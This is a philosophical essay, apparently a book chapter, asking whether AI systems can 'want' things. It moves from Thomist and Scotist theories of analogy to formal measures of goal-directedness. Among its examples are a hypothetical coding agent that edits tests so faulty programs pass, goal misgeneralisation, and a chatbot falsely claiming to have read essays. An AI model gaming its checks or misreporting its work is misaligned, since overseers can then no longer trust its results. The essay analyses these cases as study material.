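The argument from artefacts becomes more than a point about words if we add a premise from *The Tendency to Good and the Will*, the part of *On Truth* in which Aquinas compares the arrow with the stone. He says there that a thing directed by another is inclined to whatever the director intends, as an arrow is directed to the archer's target. He uses this premise to argue that all natural things tend to good, since God directs them and God's own end is goodness itself. If the premise held for AI, it would be very reassuring, because an agent would tend to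 whatever its developers intended.

But archers sometimes miss, so the premise can't mean that the arrow always arrives where the archer wants it to. Perhaps it means that the arrow's end is whatever the archer has in mind, even if the arrow misses. This causes no confusion with arrows, because they have no inclination of their own that we could mistake for the archer's aim. A stone does have an inner principle, so we have to consider what it inclines the stone to do as well as what the director intended. Aquinas doesn't need to separate the two, because God knows exactly what he puts into the stone, but developers don't have that knowledge of a trained model.

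Developers train a model on scores rather than writing in its tendencies one by one, and several different tendencies may earn the same score. Suppose they want a robot to find the green door, and in every training maze the green door is at the right-hand end. A robot that heads for green doors and a robot that heads right will get identical rewards. The developers can't tell from the scores which one they have, and they may find out only when the robot is put in a maze with the green door on the left.

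Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. As Fourie summarises it, the system remains competent but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Unlike a stray arrow, the robot that heads right goes round obstacles, opens gates and efficiently reaches the wrong end of the maze.

A Thomist could adapt two replies from Aquinas's works. One is in *Divine Providence does not entirely Exclude Evil from Things*, a chapter of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, where he says that a perfectly skilled craftsman may still produce faulty work if his tool is faulty. By analogy, the developers aimed at the green door, but the training process was a faulty tool. The premise would then hold whenever the tools are sound.

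But the tool may not have been faulty. The training process was supposed to raise the reward, and it did. The developers made the mistake when they chose the mazes, which makes them unlike a perfectly skilled craftsman. Aquinas's own example of a defect suggests a further problem. In *That Evil in things is beside the Intention of the Agent*, from the same work, he says that a limp follows from crooked legs. A limp is regular, so looking at the man's legs helps more in predicting how he will walk than knowing where he intends to go.

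The same chapter contains the other reply, that any result of an action that differs from what the agent intended is beside the intention. Another passage of the work, in the English version titled *Of God and His Creatures*, adds that good can be an active cause of evil only accidentally. On this account, heading right is an accidental effect of training and was never anyone's goal.

That seems correct as a description of the developers, but a tendency with an accidental origin can be as strong and steady as any other. An unplanned child still grows up and gets hungry. The reply therefore saves the premise by narrowing it: a directed thing tends toward what its director intends to the extent that the directing succeeds. The narrower premise is believable, but it no longer allows anyone to infer an agent's tendencies from its developers' intentions without first finding out whether the training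 succeeded, which they can do only by examining the agent.

An unintended tendency is also a problem for the view that machines "want" only by attribution. If nobody wants the robot to go right, its "wanting" can't be named after a human wish. The tendency belongs to the arrangement that training produced, not to the material in the way that burning belongs to the wood of the bed. If engineers copy the robot's numbers onto different chips, the new robot will head right too, and if they reset the numbers, the old chips will lose the tendency. So "the robot wants to go right" must be true by proportionality or as a metaphor, or else it is false.

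### Four machines

Cajetan did not have machines like these in mind, so applying his terms to them extends his theory. The easiest case is a thermostat set to twenty degrees. "It wants the room at twenty" is attribution, because the householder wants that temperature and has turned the dial to it. But the device also has a tendency of its own, and in one respect it does more than the stone. Aquinas says in *De veritate* that things that move themselves have one part that moves another, and that a stone is too simple for this, whereas a thermostat switches on a boiler.

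An analogy of proportionality, in which the setting stands to the temperature as a desire stands to its object, is weak. When the boiler breaks, a cold person fetches a blanket, but the thermostat keeps signalling for heat. If the householder hangs it above a radiator, it keeps that patch of wall at twenty degrees while the rest of the room stays cold. Even a thermostat can fail the archer's premise, and saying that it "wants the room at twenty" won't help anyone find the fault.

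With a satnav, the difficulty is to identify the person whose wish is involved. A driver who says "it wants us to take the motorway" has usually typed in a destination, and the program has calculated the quickest way there. The instruction is a sign of what would serve the driver's wish, much as urine is a sign of an animal's health. This is attribution to the driver, because all the old instructions disappear if the driver enters another destination, even though the satnav may seem stubborn when it works out a new route after every missed turning. But if the manufacturer took money to send drivers past certain petrol stations, the detour would serve the manufacturer's wish, and a driver who tried to rewrite the sentence with a person as its subject would have a reason to ask whose wish it was.

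A chatbot told to play a pirate may write that it wants gold. The want can't be attributed to the user, who wants a convincing pirate and not gold. The exemplars are the greedy pirates in the stories that the model learned from. The chatbot's words have the outward form of greed, much as Boethius's painted animal has the outward form of an animal, and the talk of gold normally stops when the user ends the game. This classification depends on the set-up, however. If a developer connects the same chatbot to a bank account and it starts transferring money, the likeness extends to its actions, and it is no longer merely depicting greed.

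Suppose developers rewarded a software-writing agent whenever its programs passed a set of automatic tests, and the agent picked up a tendency to edit the tests so that faulty programs pass. "It wants the tests to pass" is partly attribution, since the developers wanted passing tests as a sign that the programs worked. But neither they nor the users wanted anyone to tamper with the tests, so attribution doesn't cover the editing. The comparison with the painted animal doesn't fit either, because the agent has really changed the files.

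An experiment could help to decide between the two remaining options, proportionality and metaphor. The developers could lock the test files. If the agent then finds another way to produce a pass, perhaps by altering the program that reports the results, something in it seems to relate to passing tests as a desire relates to its object. If it tries the same edit again and then stops, it probably has a habit that resembles wanting in one respect, and "wants" is a metaphor. In both cases the agent will probably tamper with unlocked tests, but the difference matters to whoever has to decide whether locking the files is enough.

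## Whether wanting could mean the same in people and machines

"Wants" may mean the same thing when applied to people and machines, although sorting a machine's "wants" into attribution, proportionality and metaphor assumes that the meaning changes. John Duns Scotus, who taught theology a generation after Aquinas, came to believe that some words apply to God and to creatures in exactly the same sense. If a word can keep its definition when applied to things that different, "wants" may be able to do so when applied to a person and a computer.

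Scotus's early works on logic treat "being" as equivocal. According to *Medieval Theories of Analogy*, he later argued that neither metaphysics nor theology would be possible without a single concept of being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scotus* reports his remark that this view threatened to "destroy all philosophy", by which he meant Aristotle's.

### A test by contradiction

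Scotus calls a concept univocal if it has enough unity that affirming and denying it of the same thing is a contradiction (quoted in *Suárez's Analogy of Being*). "Dog" fails this test because someone who says that Sirius is a dog and is not a dog may mean that it is the Dog Star but not an animal. "Healthy" fails too. A tuna can be in good condition but full of mercury, so it is true to say that it is a healthy fish and that it is not healthy to eat.

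Suppose one engineer says that an agent wants its tests to pass, and another says that it doesn't. They contradict each other only if they mean the same thing by "wants", and one way to check is to ask what would change their minds. The first might drop the claim on learning that the agent quits as soon as it reaches a locked file, and the second only on learning that the agent feels something. Both could then be right, because they are using different concepts.

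The test can expose a mix-up of this kind, but it doesn't show that a single concept covers both people and machines. Scotus has another argument for that.

### Sure of the pursuit, unsure of the feeling

The argument starts from the premise, set out in *Scotus, Aquinas, & Radical Orthodoxy*, that if you are certain about one concept and doubtful about others, the first is different from the others. Scotus adds, in a passage quoted in the First Things article *A word for Scotus*, that a person can be certain that God is a being while doubting whether God is finite or infinite. So the concept of being is different from the concepts of a finite being and an infinite being. Both contain it, and it is neutral between them.

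The argument extends easily to wanting. A naturalist who keeps putting twigs in a wasp's path can become certain that it is heading for its nest and still have no idea whether it feels anything. An engineer who watches an agent try one route after another to finish a task can likewise be certain of what it is pursuing without knowing whether it feels anything. So the concept of pursuing an outcome includes neither the presence nor the absence of feeling. A person who longs for a job and a machine that feels no longing can both pursue an outcome in the same sense of "pursue".

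A view held by some of Aquinas's followers suggests an answer. They thought that an analogical word may stand for an ordered cluster of concepts, perhaps joined by "or", so someone who is certain that the word applies may be certain only that at least one of the concepts does. If a friend says there is a bat in the cupboard, you can be sure there is a bat without knowing whether it is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. That doesn't show that "bat" has a neutral meaning common to both. But until you know which it is, you can predict very little about what will happen when you open the cupboard. The naturalist, however, can predict that the wasp will go round the next twig without settling whether it feels, which is a fair sign that "pursues" has content of its own that doesn't depend on whether the wasp feels.

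The argument can't show that this neutral concept is what "wants" means. Many people are certain that an agent pursues an outcome but doubt that it wants that outcome. By Scotus's premise, their concept of wanting must differ from their concept of pursuing. Both sides can therefore share a word for the neutral concept and still disagree about "wants".

Sharing a concept doesn't commit anyone to a shared nature. Duns Scotus insisted that his thesis was about concepts, not things, and he agreed with his opponents that God and creatures have no reality in common. His *Ordinatio* considers the objection that God and creatures fall wholly on opposite sides of a contradiction, since creatures depend on something else and God does not, and that no concept can apply to two such things in the same sense. One could raise the same objection about the living and the lifeless. But the general rule behind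 it looks false, since a hen and a brick can each weigh two kilograms in the same sense of "weigh".

### A want as a job to do

In *Functionalism and Theological Language* (1985), the philosopher William Alston proposes a way to build such shared concepts. He draws on functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a desire because of what it does. A functional definition picks out a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever the thing that has it is made of. Alston compares this to defining a loudspeaker as anything that turns electronic signals into sound, whether the cone is paper or plastic.

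Alston says that a person wants an outcome if believing that an action leads to it increases their tendency to do that action. The tendency will lead to the action if the person has the ability and opportunity, unless stronger tendencies oppose it. He refers to a tendency because people don't always do what they believe will bring about an outcome they want. They may want something else more, dislike the action, prefer another way of getting there, have scruples, lack the opportunity, or be too upset to go through with it. Alston calls a want in this sense a "goal-setting" state. It covers cravings, aversions, interests and moral standards, and the definition doesn't mention feelings.

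Alston was interested in God, so he checked whether the definition still applies to a being without a body, outside time and without any limitations. He argues that acting is fundamentally bringing about a change in the world by an act of will, which humans do by moving their limbs. A definition that describes one state leading to another can't apply to a timeless being, but some laws describe what is true of a mind at a single moment, such as what it intends given what it wants and believes, and these still could. A being without limitations has no gap between intending and doing, and the many human kinds of wanting reduce to recognising that something is good. Much of the human case does not carry over, but Alston thinks that a common core remains and that the differences lie in how each being realises it. He points out that a meeting and a train of thought can similarly both be orderly,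 though very different things make them so.

Alston says in a note that he is "by no means endorsing" the view that psychological terms apply in the same sense to people and computers, although machines look like an easier case than God. They have bodies and exist in time, and functionalists partly modelled their theory on computers. Alston also doesn't claim that ordinary mental concepts are wholly functional. Critics object that functional definitions leave out what a pain feels like, or how a belief can be about something. He answers that a partly functional concept is enough for his purpose, which is to show that we could give words a common meaning, whether or not they already have it.

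The definition excludes some machines. A thermostat keeps signalling for heat when the boiler is broken, because nothing in it registers whether signalling leads to warmth. But suppose an AI agent updating some software reads that the usual command is broken and that another one works, and switches to the other. Information about what leads to the outcome has changed what the agent tends to do. One can still ask whether that information amounts to a belief, and a functionalist will answer by looking at what other effects the information has on the agent.

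### Thermostats, chess programs and Searle's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was more willing to ascribe beliefs and goals to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he gives a thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and one goal, that the room should be all right. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, which comes close to requiring that the words mean the same in both cases. He treated usefulness as a separate matter and admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He chose the thermostat because a simple example makes it clear what is being ascribed.

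The thermostat may not meet McCarthy's own standard. If you hear that a person believes the room is too cold, you expect them to close the window or accept a jumper, but if you hear the same about a thermostat, you learn only that it is sending a signal.

Daniel Dennett, who named the intentional stance, held that if we can reliably predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, then it has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. To make the prediction, we work out what the thing ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then what a rational agent with those beliefs and wants would do. Dennett excludes objects such as lecterns by asking whether the method tells us anything we didn't already know. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and thinks that keeping still is the best way to do so, but we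 could have predicted that it would stay there without attributing beliefs or wants to it.

Dennett also repeats a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, although nothing of the kind was written in any line of the program. Dennett does not think this counts against the description. Alston's definition requires more, namely a state that works together with beliefs to produce tendencies, so a functionalist would still want to know what in the program kept bringing the queen out.

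John Searle rejected this whole way of talking in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). People say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, but Searle replied that we credit machines with such states by metaphor and analogy, which proves nothing about the machines. He thought people talk this way because tools are extensions of their purposes. That explanation fits what the scholastics called attribution better than it fits metaphor, since the door is said to "know" because of what its owner wants it to do. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, apply Searle's phrase "metaphorical attribution" to everyday remarks that a test or a search "found" something.

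Searle's best-known argument imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands neither the questions nor the answers, and Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He argues that a robot with such a program inside it might likewise move around and pick things up, but would have no states that are about anything, and so no desires. In his view, it would lack whatever causal powers allow a brain to produce such states.

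Many philosophers dispute Searle's conclusion, some because they think the whole system might understand even if the man doesn't. Searle's argument takes for granted that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. With a rule book for chess, the man could beat you without wanting to win or even knowing that he was playing. So even if Searle is right, his view gives no reason to expect an agent without real desires to play worse chess, or to be less persistent, than one with them.

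### What philosophers find missing in language models

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the current disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Whether a machine could want something in the same sense as a person depends largely on which condition for desire a writer treats as essential.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), look for two conditions that nearly every theory of belief and desire includes: representing the world, and having robust dispositions to act. They think that language models do represent the world. One of their main examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Separate classifiers, trained on the model's internal activity, identified whether each of the sixty-four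 squares was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. Training had also left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The model played those games equally well, so it had not simply memorised its training games.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models meet the condition about action. A small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see a single goal behind that behaviour. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent, such as one that wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry, or that all the conversations may serve one steady goal, such as pleasing the user. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) raises a similar worry, that a model's inconsistent answers may not reflect any stable state that works as a belief, and treats the matter as "largely an empirical"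 one.

Agents provide better evidence, because a coding agent can break a job into parts, write a plan, follow it and try again when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still see complications, because the user sets the goal, each session begins without memory of the last, and the behaviour comes from a mix of training, standing instructions and requests with no clear order of priority.

The objection that the user chose the agent's goal is weak, since a builder can want to finish a wall that the client decided on. Forgetting doesn't rule out wanting either, since a man with severe amnesia can want his lunch. The objection that the goal is pieced together from different parts is more serious, because it is then doubtful that any one description of the goal will predict what the agent does when its instructions conflict.

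*AI Wellbeing* (2025) is more confident, concluding that a wide range of theories allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. One version of functionalism, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, defines desires as whatever states make certain everyday truisms true, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. Language agents qualify almost directly, because their designers intend the sentences inside them to work roughly as the truisms describe. Another version takes its requirements from scientific psychology, and *AI Wellbeing* grants that a machine built so differently from a human may not meet them. Two functionalists can therefore disagree about the same agent because one requires more of a state before counting it as a desire.

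*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) begins with the idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a photocopier or a printing press, that passes on what people wrote and wants nothing itself. One objection is that models produce sentences nobody wrote. Lederman and Mahowald answer that new sentences can inherit their meaning from the human writing behind them.

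New names for new things are harder to explain. Suppose a model invents a board game, calls it "Tarnwick" and keeps using the name. No human author ever used "Tarnwick" for that game, so it is difficult to say how the name came to refer to it unless the model intended it to. A model with beliefs, desires and intentions, more like a librarian than a library, would solve the problem. Lederman and Mahowald point out that philosophers who judge such states by behaviour, as Dennett does, can grant them to a model without calling it conscious, provided that desires are a good explanation of what it writes. One could reply that the user gives "Tarnwick" its reference by adopting the name. That reply works less well for an agent that names a file and later looks for it when nobody is reading its output.

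Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that chatbots lack the intention to communicate, so their output is literally meaningless and has meaning only within a game of make-believe. Make-believe can still convey facts. In an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, saying that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot tells someone where it is. Mallory writes about language, but the idea could be extended to desire, treating "the agent wants the tests to pass" as a useful pretence. However, the pretence about Italy works only because the coastline is shaped like a boot. Similarly, if pretending that an agent has a desire lets us predict what it will do, something about the agent must explain why.

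Stone and Stojnić don't think pretence is needed. They argue that chatbots' sentences have their ordinary meaning even if the machines have no intentions or desires. In a conversation they discuss, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays. It replied that it was reading "every word", which was meaningful but false, because it had not retrieved them. By the same reasoning, "I want to help you" can have its ordinary meaning when a chatbot produces it and still be poor evidence that the chatbot wants anything.

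At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans. They reason that ChatGPT answers questions, that anything that answers questions performs actions, that anything that performs actions has intentions, and that anything with intentions has the goal of realising them. On this account, what matters is intentional action, which ChatGPT performs. They leave consciousness out of the book, and they argue that critics are wrong to deny models a mind because of a supposed inability to feel pleasure.

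They make a good case that describing how a model works doesn't show that it is just autocomplete. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, they point out, but nobody infers that he is just a basketball player. Fortnow's remark that a computer only follows its instructions also leaves the "only" unsupported. To justify it, a critic would have to show that the instructions explain everything about the behaviour and that attributing goals to the computer would explain nothing more.

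Cappelen and Dever's argument starts from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions, so "answers" must be put to Scotus's test just as "wants" must. An answering machine answers the telephone without intending anything. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that people answer questions for a reason, because of what they want and believe. If having such a reason is part of what "answers" means, then saying that ChatGPT answers questions already assumes that it has desires. If it isn't, we need some other ground for inferring desires from answers. Cappelen and Dever say that each step need only be a reasonable inference, and with people it is. But it is reasonable because of our experience of people, and critics of the argument doubt that this experience carries over to machines.

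### Whether analogy needs a common core

A Thomist could accept every experimental result in this debate and still object that the common core leaves out what makes human wanting count as wanting. For Aquinas, the human will inclines towards what reason understands as good, and even an animal's thirst serves the animal's own life. Without these features, a state that makes certain actions more likely may not be even a thin kind of wanting, just as a glove has the shape of a hand but is not a thin kind of hand. Thomists also thought it inappropriate to call a word univocal when the things it applies to have no common nature, and they would say that a person and a computer have none.

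This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the core is all there is to human wanting. Alston doesn't claim that, and he thinks Aquinas came close to his own position. Aquinas separates the property that a word like "good" signifies from the way the word signifies it, and holds that God and creatures share only the property. That suggests an abstract feature that each has in a different way. Alston remarks that neither Aquinas nor his followers went on to say that the word is univocal to that extent.

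Scotus went further and held that analogy itself tacitly relies on univocal concepts, which keep the same meaning across uses. In the seventeenth century, the Scotist Bartholomaeus Mastrius argued that every analogy logically reduces to either univocity or equivocation. The modern scholar Richard Cross defends a similar reading of Scotus.

The objection is strong against proportionality. Someone who says that a state of an agent is related to finished tasks as thirst is related to water has to say what the relation is. Suppose they answer that thirst redirects the search when one route fails. If "redirects" means the same for the agent as for the thirsty person, the analogy has a univocal core. If it means something merely similar, we can ask in what respect it is similar, and the likeness remains unexplained until some answer uses a term univocally.

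Attribution looks like a counterexample, because a dog and its dinner share no feature that makes both of them healthy. But "health" must still mean the same thing in the definitions of a healthy dog and a healthy dinner, or the definitions would be unrelated. This falls short of what the Scotists wanted, which was a concept that applies to both things, because health in this sense belongs only to the dog.

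Thomists reply that a likeness between relations gives a word enough unity. Cajetan, who ranked proportionality above attribution, argued that a proportional word can serve in a valid proof without having a single definition. The disagreement makes less difference to claims about AI agents than one might expect. A Scotist can say that "wants" means, in both people and agents, a state that redirects action towards an outcome, and that people also have feeling and understanding. A Thomist can say that the word has two definitions, but that the agent's state redirects its actions as a person's desire redirects theirs. Both would have to give up the claim that an agent wants something if it always stopped at the first obstacle, and neither could infer from the word alone that an agent suffers when it fails.

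## Saying what the system does without the word "want"

A Scotist and a Thomist who disagree about "wants" can still agree on what an agent does if they describe it without that word. Yudkowsky and Soares begin such a description by defining wanting as reliable steering, with or without feelings. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that such a system anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. People can test whether a particular agent fits this description by putting an obstacle in its way and watching what it does.

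Steering comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, starts with a rock rolling down a hill, which doesn't steer at all. If an object kept changing course to avoid ravines and reached the bottom, Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it behaved as though it wanted to be lower. A thermostat steers a little, since it keeps a house between 70 and 74°F in most weather. But as the broken boiler showed, nothing in it registers whether its signals have any effect.

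A digger wasp is harder to classify. She drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was indoors. She dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported that he repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Both wasps behave the same way when nobody moves the cricket, so an observer has to move it to see the difference.

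### Any behaviour fits some goal

The definition doesn't restrict which outcomes count, so every system fits it. A broken toy robot twitching on the floor, for example, is perfectly achieving the goal of making exactly those twitches at exactly those moments. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves the general result that for any behaviour in any environment, some reward function makes that behaviour the best possible. So we learn nothing about the robot by saying that it acts as if it wants something.

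The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point against a common argument that advanced AI must pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his reasoning in two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, meaning some way of assigning numbers to outcomes, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The reasoning is sound. If "goal" is defined broadly enough to cover a robot's harmless twitching, then a warning about AI can't rest on the system having a goal in that sense alone.

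Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour fits some goal but thinks people conclude too much from this, because a consideration can make a behaviour less likely without ruling it out. Grace also thinks that what is inside a system matters, and gives the example of two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually. A system whose internal preferences conflict may likewise change in ways that its behaviour so far doesn't reveal, if it or its makers can notice the conflict and correct it. Grace admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure to change is.

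People who can't see inside a system need another way to avoid attributing empty goals to it. The easiest is to predict the outcome before watching. Nobody could have predicted the robot's exact twitches, but "it will get round the next ravine" is a prediction that can fail. Researchers have also developed formal methods that compare a description in terms of goals with a rival description.

### Goals against mechanisms

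Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take the rival to be a mechanical description. They call a system a device if the best account of it is a set of reactions, such as "when there is a wall ahead, turn". They call it an agent if the best account names a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. (This is a wider sense of "agent" than a language model running in a loop with tools.)

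Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. For a thermostat, a mechanical description and one that uses "want" are about equally simple. For the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that proposes moves, a mechanical description would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. This part of the program only reacts to the board in front of it, so a goal can be a good description even of a system that merely reacts.

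The best description may also depend on what someone needs to know. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that we may want to describe a robot as an agent while it is running and as a piece of metal when we recycle it.

Orseau and colleagues begin with even odds that a system is an agent or a device. They calculate the probability of its observed moves if it were an agent pursuing one of a list of goals (A), and if it were a device following reaction rules (D). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on evidence, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D).

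They tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible reaction rules linked the triangle's next move to its last move and what was directly ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classed as a device, although a spectator might have said it wanted to avoid walls. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent.

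The triangle could also pursue a goal badly and still count as an agent. In one run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to one. The balloon was hard to reach, and simple reactions poorly explained how the triangle had got there.

The calculation picks the better of two explanations even if both are bad. Given a hundred random moves, it put the probability of a device at 92%, though no reaction rule predicted them well. The result also depends on which goals are listed. A triangle that moved steadily towards an empty corner would be heading for none of the four balloons, so the calculation might well classify it as a device. The same could happen with an AI system if its examiners never thought of the outcome it was steering towards.

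### How much better than guessing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random guessing as the rival instead. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given outcome. For a single decision, their measure comes to this:

G = max E[ ln q(a | s) − ln(1/n) ]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- G is the goal-directedness of the system's behaviour towards a particular outcome. A utility function, U, defines the outcome by assigning numbers to results, for example +1 for getting some cheese and −1 for not getting it.
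- s is the situation the system faces, a is the action it takes, and n is the number of actions open to it.
- q(a | s) is the probability that a prediction gives to action a in situation s. The predictions come from imaginary systems that achieve U to different degrees, from the worst possible result to the best. Each behaves as randomly as it can while still achieving its own level of U.
- E means the average over the situations that arise and the actions that the real system takes in them.
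- ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a probability is 0 for a certainty and becomes more negative as the probability falls.
- max means that we use whichever of the imaginary systems predicts the real one best.

The term ln(1/n) is the score for guessing at random, so G measures how much better the best prediction scores. For a series of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues add up these differences.

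Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor can go left or right, and there is cheese at one end. A random guesser gives each direction a probability of 1/2 and scores ln(1/2), which is −0.69. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 1 and scores ln 1, which is 0. G is then 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or ln 2.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese only 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8 and the other move 0.2. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is −0.50, so G is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse moves at random, no prediction scores better than guessing, and G is 0. MacDermott and colleagues give the same figures for the first two mice and prove that random behaviour always scores zero.

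A mouse that goes the right way four times out of five therefore gets little more than a quarter of the maximum score. The maximum also grows with the number of decisions. For ten choices like this one it is 6.9, so raw scores from a short task and a long one aren't comparable.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score. A system can't score above zero for an outcome it can't affect, so a mouse doesn't count as goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather.

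The problem of the twitching robot returns if U can assign numbers to the system's own movements, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing outcomes that don't include the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. For an agent, it would make more sense to measure changes outside the text, such as which files exist afterwards or where the money has gone.

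The score is also lower when the goal is easy to reach. In a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to as many as four. The score of the best possible behaviour fell, because many ways of moving around will hit a large target. For the same reason, if nearly every way of doing a task would increase an agent's use of computing power, an increase is weak evidence that the agent was steering towards computing power.

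The measure covers only the situations in which someone applies it, which is its most serious limit for safety. The robot that learned to head right did so in mazes where the green door was always at the right-hand end. In those mazes, "reach the green door" and "reach the right-hand end" predict its moves equally well and get equal scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's circumstances might separate true goals from spurious ones. Kenton and colleagues include such a change in their definition of an agent, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if it were aware that its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails this test because it would go on signalling for heat even if an electrician crossed its wires so that the signal for heat turned on the cooling.

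Exact measures of this kind are also hard to compute outside small simulations. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a simpler test, which they tried in toy environments. It checks whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many reward functions that each give rewards in only a few situations.

### Is the measurement objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that more computing power would solve the problem. They ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They also ask whether it would chase a replacement piece, or settle for cheese it could eat only later. Similarly, a tennis player may aim to win the match, or to win it within a certain time. Some of these goals are more detailed versions of others, and there is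 no general way to tell which one a system has.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise another difficulty, which arises when agents interact. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what it expects the first to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. AI agents that share a computer system with people and other agents present the same problem. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

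They are right that no score can single out the one true goal. But for most practical purposes, we need to tell two candidate goals apart only where they lead to different behaviour, and an experimenter can intervene in those cases. If you swap the cheese for a biscuit and the mouse eats it, "any food" was a better description than "cheese". The experimenter chooses which descriptions to compare, but that choice doesn't affect whether the mouse eats the biscuit.

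### What a model does and what it could do

A system may fail to achieve a goal because it lacks the ability, or because it doesn't use the ability it has. To distinguish these cases, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A model's score is its improvement over random behaviour, divided by the improvement it would achieve if it used its abilities fully.

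Suppose a model has to build a tall tower out of two blocks. Towers built from random pairs average 14 centimetres. The model would average 17 if it made full use of its ability to measure blocks, but it actually averages 16, so its score is (16 − 14) / (17 − 14), or about 0.67. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 by making full use of its ability, and so score much higher than a very capable model that uses little of its own.

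The experiments used a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also had to build the two towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's own and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The last task combined all of this with unknown heights.

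Everitt and colleagues measured each model's abilities by testing it on each part of the task separately, such as asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those error rates would do on the whole task if it applied its abilities fully.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't fully use their abilities, even on these modest tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The towers it built were not the best available. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but when it also had to plan the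 arrangement, it did no better than the other models.

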